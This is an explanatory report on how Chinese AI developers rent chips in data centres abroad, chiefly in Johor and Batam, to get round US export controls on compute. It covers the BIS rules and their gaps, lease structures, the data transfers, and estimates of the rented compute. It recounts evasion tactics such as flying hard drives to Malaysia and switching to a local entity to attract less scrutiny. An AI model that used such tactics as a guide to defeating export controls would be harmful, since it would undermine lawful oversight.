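# Offshore training and remote cloud access as ways round national limits on AI computing power

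## What is a compute limit, and why did it leave renting open?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A compute limit is any state rule that caps compute, requires a licence for it or keeps it from someone. The best-known example is a set of export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. This limit is unilateral, meaning that one state or bloc imposes it without the others, so a Chinese developer who cannot import the chips may still use them by renting time on machines in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and sending the work there over a network. Export lawyers call this remote access, and most customers know it as cloud computing. For most of cloud computing's history, American export law did not restrict it.

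The effect of a unilateral limit depends on leakage, the share of the suppressed activity that reappears elsewhere because of the limit. Offshore capacity may also build up into a regional overhang, which is compute in one region that its operators could switch to frontier training before those who set the limit could respond.

### Why governments regulate the hardware

Training a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and compute is the easiest of these for a state to control. Someone can email an algorithm abroad and still keep a copy. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Serious buyers order them by the thousand, and the buildings that house them use enough electricity to be noticeable. Officials can count the chips, and a government with authority over the makers can stop a sale.

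The official American reasons for the limits are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gave them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule issued that October. BIS argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and can make military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate. It also cited high-tech surveillance. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the business that American firms gave up. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep these as focused as it could.

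### Chips, clusters and the size of a training run

These chips are data-centre processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers join thousands of them into a cluster, a group of machines with links fast enough for them to work on one job.

The connections between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security described a supercomputer as thousands of cores working in parallel in one location over a high-speed connection, and excluded computers joined over long distances only by the internet. In the same document, it invited engineers to propose chips that it could exempt from control. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second across the set's boundary.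 The owner could train small and medium models on such a set, but could not usefully combine many sets to train a large one.

In a training run, a cluster processes data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model performs well. A frontier training run is close to the largest anyone has yet carried out, so the size that counts as "frontier" keeps rising.

The unit of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A count of FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second measures speed. The compute that goes into a training run is then a product of four terms:

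training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that the cluster achieves. It stays well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. One of Nvidia's H100 chips has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer ran 10,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days.

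American regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers in the operation. The H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832 (National Law Review, 2026), and that of Nvidia's newer B300 is about 54,000. Multiplying by bit length allows a fair comparison between number formats, because a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP in both formats. BIS adopted the measure in October 2023 after companies told it that they could calculate the previous measure in more than one way.

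TPP covers only the first two terms of the formula. A thousand H100s have the same combined TPP whether they run for a week or three years, but at equal utilisation the longer run performs more than 150 times as many FLOP. A TPP threshold therefore limits capacity, while a FLOP threshold limits a particular project. Neither unit depends on location. The 10,000 chips in the example produce the same model in Shanghai, Johor or Texas, whoever owns them.

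### Four things a limit can bind

A legislator who wants to restrict training has to attach the restriction to something outside the formula, usually the chip's location, its owner, its user, or the market where the developer sells the finished model. If the limit covers only the location, a developer can train on chips in another country. If it covers only the owner, a developer can rent chips from an owner outside the limit. If it covers only the user, a company outside the limit can do the training and hand over the model. If it covers only the market, a developer can train anywhere and keep the model in-house or sell it in other countries.

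A government can restrict several of these at once, but some are easier to check than others. An inspector can check location by visiting a data centre and counting the racks. Ownership takes more work to check, because a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Beijing. The user is harder still, because customers change from one contract to the next and the evidence of who they are is in the cloud provider's records. American controls followed roughly this order of difficulty, starting with location in 2022 and adding ownership in 2023. Renting stayed open because closing it would have meant restricting the user.

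### Export law covers goods, and renting is a service

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, govern commodities, software and technology, where "technology" means technical know-how such as plans and manuals. Someone may need a licence to export one of these from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the regulations also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, so a chip made in Taiwan can still be subject to them in a Malaysian data centre. This does not settle whether the regulations also cover the calculations that the chip performs for a customer.

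The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the renting of computing power long before anyone rented clusters to train large AI models. In October 2008, an applicant asked how the export regulations applied to companies that had begun to sell computing capacity over the internet. BIS replied in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing this capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). BIS therefore concluded that a provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It also said that the provider was not the exporter of any results the customer took away.

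The opinion had exceptions. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions for using the system would be exporting them. An older provision on the conduct of US persons also covered services of every kind, so an American provider needed a licence if it knew its machines would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Under these regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, but BIS did not ask providers to seek out that knowledge.

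A less noticed part of the letter concerned the machines themselves. Exporters could ship some computers without an individual licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no physical or "computational" access to them. BIS held that this condition still applied when the computer's new owner used it to sell a service that the regulations did not cover, but it exempted pooled clouds in which nobody could tell which machine was serving which user. So even in 2009 BIS could restrict remote users by attaching conditions to the export of the hardware, though it disclaimed authority over the renting itself.

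The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated its view five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with customers abroad who used a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that no software is exported, because the user sends data in and receives processed data back. This applied even to a foreign government that would have needed a licence to obtain the program itself.

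These letters were a rather weak basis for a market in AI clusters. Each answered one applicant, and the 2009 letter ends with a warning that different facts might bring different obligations. That letter was based on facts from 2008, in which customers ran "pre-determined programs" on loosely coupled machines and the provider could not see what those programs were. A company that leases several thousand AI chips to one named tenant for months is providing a different service, and may know what the tenant is building. Still, providers had little other guidance, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the 2009 letter as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

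### October 2022: where the chip stands

The present controls rest on a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also covered a wider range of chips and computer parts if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP per second) in double precision, or 200 petaflops in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rest of the rule dealt with chip factories and their equipment. In January 2023 BIS added Macau in another rule with the same title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

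The chip controls depended on where the chips were sent, so they did not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country or a foreign cloud provider with Chinese customers. Within a year, BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and "accessing and operating" data centres outside China that held such chips. It had also learned that some chips just outside the original definition could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

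### October 2023: who owns it

The October 2023 rule, effective that November, changed the test for chips first. BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others, from the test, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The top tier of control now covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's figure. It also covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more whose performance was high for their area, so that a buyer could not assemble the same power from a larger number of small chips. A second tier covered somewhat weaker chips on easier terms.

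BIS then extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. It would normally approve applications for most of the added countries, but would normally refuse them for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not added.

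For countries off the list, BIS wrote a different test. Under section 744.23(a)(3), an exporter needed a licence to send the listed chips to those countries if it knew the chips were destined "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. This report calls such an entity a "covered company". BIS moved the part about top-tier chips to another section in January 2025, but confirmed in 2026 that it was still enforcing the requirement for covered companies located abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

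Under this test, two data centres in Malaysia can be treated differently. The first belongs to the local subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company, so its chips are for a covered company and the supplier needs a licence. The second belongs to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, which buys the same chips and rents them to a developer in Beijing. Malaysia was not a listed destination, and the buyer is not a covered company. The developer receives a service, which under the 2009 advice fell outside the regulations, so on that reading nobody needs a licence.

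Many firms took it that way, and the 2023 rule gave them grounds. BIS said it wanted to stop covered companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to go on training their models, and its example of a target was a cloud provider headquartered in China but operating elsewhere. The same example appears in section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, as of February 2025. It describes a Chinese company running a data centre abroad, which is a different case from a Chinese company renting computing power in someone else's. At the end of the 2023 document, BIS also asked the public what additional regulations might be warranted for customers who use rented infrastructure to develop large AI models, and how a provider would recognise that a customer was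 doing so. This is perhaps stronger evidence, because BIS would hardly have worded the question that way if it believed it had already prohibited such renting.

BIS later supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over access to chips through cloud services. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency apparently believed the existing statute was not enough. In 2025, BIS also declined to enforce newer restrictions that would have limited cloud services provided to China, according to the National Law Review.

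The stricter reading has some support. "For an entity" can mean "on behalf of an entity", and a data centre that a landlord fills with chips to serve one Chinese tenant is in an ordinary sense built for that tenant. In 2023 BIS complained of Chinese companies "accessing" foreign data centres as well as operating them. In the same document it took a broad view of transfers, saying that sending a machine out for repair counts as one because it changes the machine's end use. But it made an exception for repairs where the technician comes to the machine and the authorised user keeps possession and control. A remote tenant never has possession, and so is more like the visiting technician than the repair shop. BIS was writing about repairs, however, so the comparison is weak evidence for either reading.

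WilmerHale describes the law on indirect access before November 2026 as "less settled", which seems fair. The exporter's duty depended on what it knew when it shipped, and the official example of the key phrase suggested that it referred to owners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS first claimed in November 2026 that the phrase had always covered some tenants.

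## How is a model trained on rented machines in another country?

Chinese developers trained models abroad while the legal position of tenants was still unsettled. By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025, reprinted from the Financial Times). People with direct knowledge said that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made only for China. Chinese companies typically leased data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese companies.

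Training a model on rented machines abroad has the same stages as training one at home, plus a transfer at the start and another at the end. The developer rents the machines, sends them its training data, supervises the job over a network and brings back the weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model on other machines.

### The contract

Under the simplest contract, the customer rents whatever machines are free by the hour and can stop at any time. This suits experiments, but a developer that needs thousands of chips side by side for three months can't rely on finding them free, so it reserves a cluster. CoreWeave is a large American neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Its customers rent whole clusters for fixed terms and pay 15 to 25 per cent of the contract's value in advance, according to notes by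 Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer. CoreWeave maintains the hardware and guarantees the customer exclusive use of perhaps 95 per cent of the chips each month. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its average contract length rose from four years to five.

Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) gives the terms of one reserved cluster in unusual detail. The company, which is listed in Tokyo, agreed to buy 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips for a data centre in Osaka, and a customer agreed to pay $135.3 million a year for three years, with an option for Datasection to extend by two. That is about $3.09 per chip per hour if the chips are available around the clock.

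Some hosts fit out a data centre for a single tenant. DIGITIMES reported that Datasection's cluster in Sydney has 10,000 of the newer B300 chips. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) lists a one-off fee of $74 million for a configuration exclusive to the customer and for designing its network and security. The customer also pays $297 million a year for the service.

A large cloud company can also lease buildings and install its own machines. Oracle was to be the sole tenant of sites on the Indonesian island of Batam with at least 120 megawatts of capacity, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025). A covered company could lease buildings too, but someone else would still have to own the American chips inside.

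### Who buys the chips

Since the 2023 rule kept covered companies from buying the chips, the buyer had to be another company, usually the host.

The owner of a cluster often finds a tenant before buying the chips. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* explains that lenders will not finance a cluster until the neocloud has a signed customer or a guarantee from a large cloud company with a good credit rating. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison paid about $100 million for 32 racks holding 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. It bought them only after the seller, an American server maker called Aivres, had found it a customer, the Chinese start-up INF Tech. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* takes this account from the Wall Street Journal. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea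 B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) also names Aivres as the supplier to Aolani Cloud, which is to own the machines that ByteDance will use.

If the Indonesian account is right, the seller knew about the Chinese tenant before it shipped anything, and the sale would not have happened without that tenant. That would make it a real example of the kind of case that favours the stricter reading of the 2023 rule.

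Many deals have more parties than these. Datasection reaches its customer through NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company with share capital of ¥10 million (about $70,000), and describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the customer was Tencent, according to Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*. An exporter in such a chain may know only the name of the next company in it.

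### Moving the data out and the weights back

Transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the speed of the line. A large company can buy a line of 10 gigabits per second, which moves 1.25 gigabytes every second. The table compares this with a line a hundred times slower, assuming both run at full speed throughout.

| What moves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second |
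|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| A large text collection | 60 terabytes | 13 hours | 56 days |
| A large video collection | 4.8 petabytes | 44 days | 12 years |

Sixty terabytes of text is roughly 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, at about four bytes each. Sending enough text to train a very large model therefore takes one night, and copying the trained model back takes less than half an hour. Video is harder to move because copying a collection can take six weeks, which is tolerable once but not every time the engineers revise it.

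In the best-known case, the developer sent its data abroad on hard drives instead of over a network. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report, described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, which the reporters did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. That would be some 2,400 chips if each server held eight, as Datasection's do. The engineers loaded the data, planning to build the model there, and later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

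Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a much larger volume, 4.8 petabytes, because it took the 80 terabytes as the content of each drive. The Journal's wording fits a total of 80 terabytes better. That total would mean 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size, whereas no hard drive on sale in 2025 held 80 terabytes.

The engineers flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second and 74 days at 100 megabits per second. The slower figure matches their estimate, so the obstacle was probably the speed of their connection rather than the distance or the amount of data. A company the size of Alibaba or Tencent would presumably have a faster connection.

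Before the trip, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be difficult once the data had left the country. Distance hinders projects that repeatedly need a large body of data stored at home or that use huge video collections, but it hardly affects training on a fixed collection of text.

### Running the job and counting the compute

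Supervising the training remotely needs little bandwidth, because the tenant's engineers send code and commands and receive logs and graphs of the model's progress. A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so a command from Beijing can reach Kuala Lumpur in a few hundredths of a second.

Broken hardware needs people on site. The average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by a team at Google, assumes one interruption per chip per year. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips has an interruption about every 53 minutes, or nearly 2,500 in 90 days. The host's technicians replace the parts, while the tenant's software saves the state of the model at intervals so that the job can resume from the last copy.

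A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second at its peak. Ten thousand of them at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days give

10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

more than twice the total for the same number of H100s. At Datasection's Osaka price this would be about $67 million of chip time, although a tenant on those terms has to commit to three years.

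For comparison, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per token for each active parameter (one the model uses for that token). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. That works out to at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within reach of the rented cluster. Epoch AI also describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025. Grok 4, the largest run known at the time, therefore used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example run is a seventh of that size, and the same cluster would need about 21 months to match Grok 4.

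A tenant can train a very large model on 10,000 rented chips, but could not have matched the biggest run of 2025 with them in any reasonable time. The largest runs have probably grown since then. To compete at that level, a tenant has to rent several times as many chips and be able to use them together.

### Why training needs one cluster and serving users does not

In the usual method of training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of data. Each group then calculates how the parameters should change, which is called the gradient. Before the next step, all the groups average their gradients so that every copy makes the same change. The data in each exchange is about the size of the model.

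When a model is trained across distant sites, exchanging gradients between them becomes the bottleneck. If a trillion-parameter model trains on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, the largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the run has about 476,000 steps. To finish in 90 days, it must complete one every 16 seconds, but sending the gradient over a line of 10 gigabits per second takes 27 minutes. That delay is trivial for sending the finished weights home once, but repeated at every step it adds up to 24 years. Epoch AI calculates that an internet connection of this speed could carry the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second. Its paper *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a V3-style model over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years.

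Serving users, which engineers call inference, has no such step. One copy of the model on a small group of machines can answer a request by itself, and the request and answer are usually short pieces of text. A company can put one copy in Frankfurt and another in Johor without the two needing to exchange anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was in talks to lease at least 8,000 chips in Europe, mainly for inference, but also asked about training clusters.

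Training and inference are becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is mostly inference, so developers can spread it over many machines with weaker connections between them. Epoch AI expects very large projects to use much of their compute to produce such attempts and generate artificial training data.

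### Training across several sites

Companies with good private networks already train across more than one building. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data centres, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI. Lockwood writes in *Multicluster training* that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI has outlined a design in which 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network would train one model of 72 trillion parameters, exchanging gradients in less than a quarter of a second at each step. The network would cost about $410 million, less than one per cent of the cost of building the data centres. But each link would need to carry six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The design is for sites that one company can connect overland, so it would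 be much harder to copy with rented clusters in Malaysia, Japan and Australia. Epoch AI expects that even within the United States, companies will prefer single large sites while they can get the electricity, because extra links add complexity and points of failure.

Another approach is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare their weights with the version from which they all started. With M sites, the average change is

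Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (starting weights − current weights at that site).

A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues from the new version. Total communication falls by a factor of H. In the example above, with H at 100, the sites would compute for about 27 minutes between exchanges, which is as long as one exchange takes. If they can compute and transmit at the same time, a line of 10 gigabits per second is just about enough.

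Communicating less often lowers the model's quality, because the copies drift apart while they train alone and the average of their changes becomes a poorer guide to the change a single cluster would have made. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation, with results getting worse as H, the number of training steps between exchanges, rises.

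The original DiLoCo also made every site wait for the slowest one. The Google team's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets each site work at its own pace and send pieces of its model to a central program. The program merges the pieces it has received once a minimum number of sites have sent theirs. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the team used this method to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second. In experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks was 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

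These results are good, but their scale is modest. A trillion-parameter model is about 80 times larger than the one in the four-region test, and would need about 80 times the bandwidth if the sites exchanged data equally often. The team used thousands of real chips and only simulated the clusters of up to 2.4 million. The tests also took place inside one company, whereas a tenant would have to coordinate several hosts with different hardware and networks. For now, a developer who wants to train a frontier model abroad has good reason to look for one large cluster. If the method works at larger scales, several medium-sized leases could replace one large one, and a limit applied to each site separately would not cover their combined capacity. The American rule of November 2026 already counts the capacity of linked data centres together.

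### What the tenant risks

A tenant can lose access to rented chips if a government changes the rules. In the second week of November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new American restrictions, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). BIS released its remote access rule a few days later. Chips already in a foreign data centre can now need American authorisation if the host starts using them for a different kind of customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A long lease therefore doesn't guarantee access. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some tenants, which creates a risk for companies that finished training long ago.

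In May 2025 BIS had already warned that supplying a data centre that trains models for companies with headquarters in China was a "red flag", a sign of possible military or weapons use that the supplier has to look into. A foreign company that did such training could be put on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, if the model could support those uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Suppliers can also set their own limits. Nvidia has reportedly told data centres to give Chinese customers no more than 49 per cent of their capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's report on Moonshot.

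The host may also withdraw for business reasons. While the Osaka site was being prepared, Datasection's customer asked for extra capacity sooner, and Datasection supplied it from another company's machines. The contract was to run for two years from September 2025 and was worth about $33 million a month by early 2026. In August 2026 Datasection cancelled its part, backdated to the previous April, in return for a $35 million fee from NowNaw, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026). Datasection called this a structuring and referral fee, which suggests that NowNaw kept the arrangement going and that the customer may have lost nothing. Still, the customer's supply depended on a contract between other companies. Datasection also announced delays at its sites in Japan, Australia and Thailand.

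Inspectors may come from the host country, the United States or the chip supplier. Malaysia's government began checking the hard-drive story within a week of its publication, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American scrutiny, said it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired a law firm to count its chips. The developer in the hard-drive case had first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian entity instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. Such an arrangement can leave the tenant worse off if an inspector finds out who it is.

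The weights are at risk of theft because other people run the machines. Datasection has outsourced part of the operation and maintenance of its first Japanese site to NowNaw, and planned to do the same in Sydney. Staff with deep enough access to a server may be able to copy what is on it, and a thief could transfer 2 terabytes as quickly as the owner could. The Sydney setup fee covered security design, which suggests that the customer took the risk seriously. Theft matters less to a developer that intends to publish the weights anyway, as Alibaba has done with many of its Qwen models.

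Chinese law limits what data a developer can send abroad. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the large technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so any training that adapts a model to a Chinese client's own records has to happen in China. A company can train a general model in Malaysia, then bring the weights back and adapt them in China, but it still needs some training capacity at home for that second step.

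## How much computing power do Chinese firms rent abroad, and where?

By late 2026 Chinese firms were renting computing power abroad equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. That was probably between a fifth and a quarter of all the AI compute available to them. These are estimates, because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers or how much each one uses, and the customers disclose very little themselves.

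The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In October 2026 it expected rented compute to reach about 24 per cent of China's total by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), an article on the Brazilian news site iG. The institute placed three quarters of the foreign data centres in South-East Asia. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian trade site ServerNews, gives the rented amounts as about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million at the end of 2027. The totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

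To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, analysts divide its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, warns that this leaves out memory and software, which affect how much work a chip can do in practice.

The amounts reported by ServerNews work out to 22 and 32 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports that the investment bank Natixis gives the Institute's figures as 23 and 32 per cent, with about two thirds of the rented compute in South-East Asia. These small differences may come from rounding or from successive versions of the estimate. None of these accounts gives a margin of error, so "24 per cent" looks more exact than it is.

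The forecast implied that China would add 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and rent 1.8 million of them, or 43 per cent. Renting therefore made up a larger share of China's expected growth than of its existing stock, at least before the American rule of November 2026.

In April 2026, a ChinaTalk writer counted about 2.7 million H100-equivalents of Chinese computing power in total, and the newsletter estimated that more than a third of it, or over 900,000, was rented abroad. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the share to about a fifth. It also estimated that Chinese labs were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters suited to frontier training, which would make the total at least 6 million. So the rented amount had probably grown a little, and the share fell because ChinaTalk's new model included far more Chinese compute of other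 kinds. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

Rented chips are usually in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use for frontier training, which is more than their share of its total compute. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, six times the training compute of Grok 4. However, no single company rents the whole pool, and much of it is used for other work.

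The true amount could be higher, because Chinese firms can also rent chips inside the United States. US-headquartered cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The estimated one million that Chinese firms rent would be only 6 per cent of that stock, so a few hundred thousand more would be hard to notice from outside. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks such renting probably happens but has little information about it. It guesses that Chinese companies prefer third countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily at home.

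### Why so much of it is in Johor

Johor is the Malaysian state just across the water from Singapore. Singapore suspended permits for new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of electricity, and still grants few. Malaysia offers tax breaks, quicker approval and industrial electricity at most half Singapore's price, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, which draws on DIGITIMES. Johor is also well connected to international submarine cables.

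ChinaTalk has used Epoch AI's site-by-site data on large data centres to look for Chinese tenants. By this count, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three data centres in Johor hold roughly 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two belong to DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and the third to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Oracle's site on Batam accounts for most of the rest. Because Epoch AI tracks very large sites, it may well miss smaller clusters in shared buildings, which could explain why the Institute for Progress estimates that a quarter or more of the rented compute is outside South-East Asia.

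ChinaTalk's count depends on its judgement that the tenants are "likely Chinese", and the evidence for that is mixed. DayOne gets about 69 per cent of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-form video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* cites industry and government sources who said that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of Johor's computing capacity. But a source familiar with DayOne said in the same article that TikTok had less than 40 per cent of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings, and that four of DayOne's five largest customers were not Asian. The source also said that TikTok used the sites for ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

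Some of these claims are compatible, because a customer can provide most of a company's current revenue but a smaller part of its future bookings. The non-Asian customers include Oracle, which rents machines out to others, so its name on a lease doesn't show who uses them. The claim about ordinary processors is more important because, if it is right, ChinaTalk may have attributed too many AI chips to ByteDance at the two largest Johor sites. But the source spoke after the new rule had put DayOne's Chinese business at risk, and so had a reason to play down the AI work.

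Natixis estimates that 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through a known owner or tenant. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 per cent. Counting only known links, the share is above 45 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand and about 15 per cent in Singapore. These percentages cover all kinds of data-centre capacity, including storage and online shops, so they cannot be compared directly with the estimates of AI chips.

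DIGITIMES expected ByteDance's capacity in Johor Bahru and nearby Kulai to reach 960 megawatts by 2027. For comparison, the research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted before the November rule that overseas leasing by all the big Chinese cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029.

### The leases that have names

Known contracts cover only a small part of the rented compute. The largest publicly known lease was between Oracle and Tencent, for 100,000 chips over five years. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled it in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of accessing restricted chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. The table lists these alongside the arrangements from the previous section.

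| Tenant | Host | Place | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Press reports |
| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka | 5,000 B200s | Company filings for the cluster, unnamed sources for the tenant |
| INF Tech | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips | Wall Street Journal report |
| Unnamed developer | Unnamed data centre | Malaysia | About 2,400 Nvidia chips | Wall Street Journal report |
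| Tencent | Oracle | Not known | 100,000 chips | Press reports; Oracle cancelled the lease |
| Moonshot | Unnamed party | Thailand | Not known | Accusation by a White House official |
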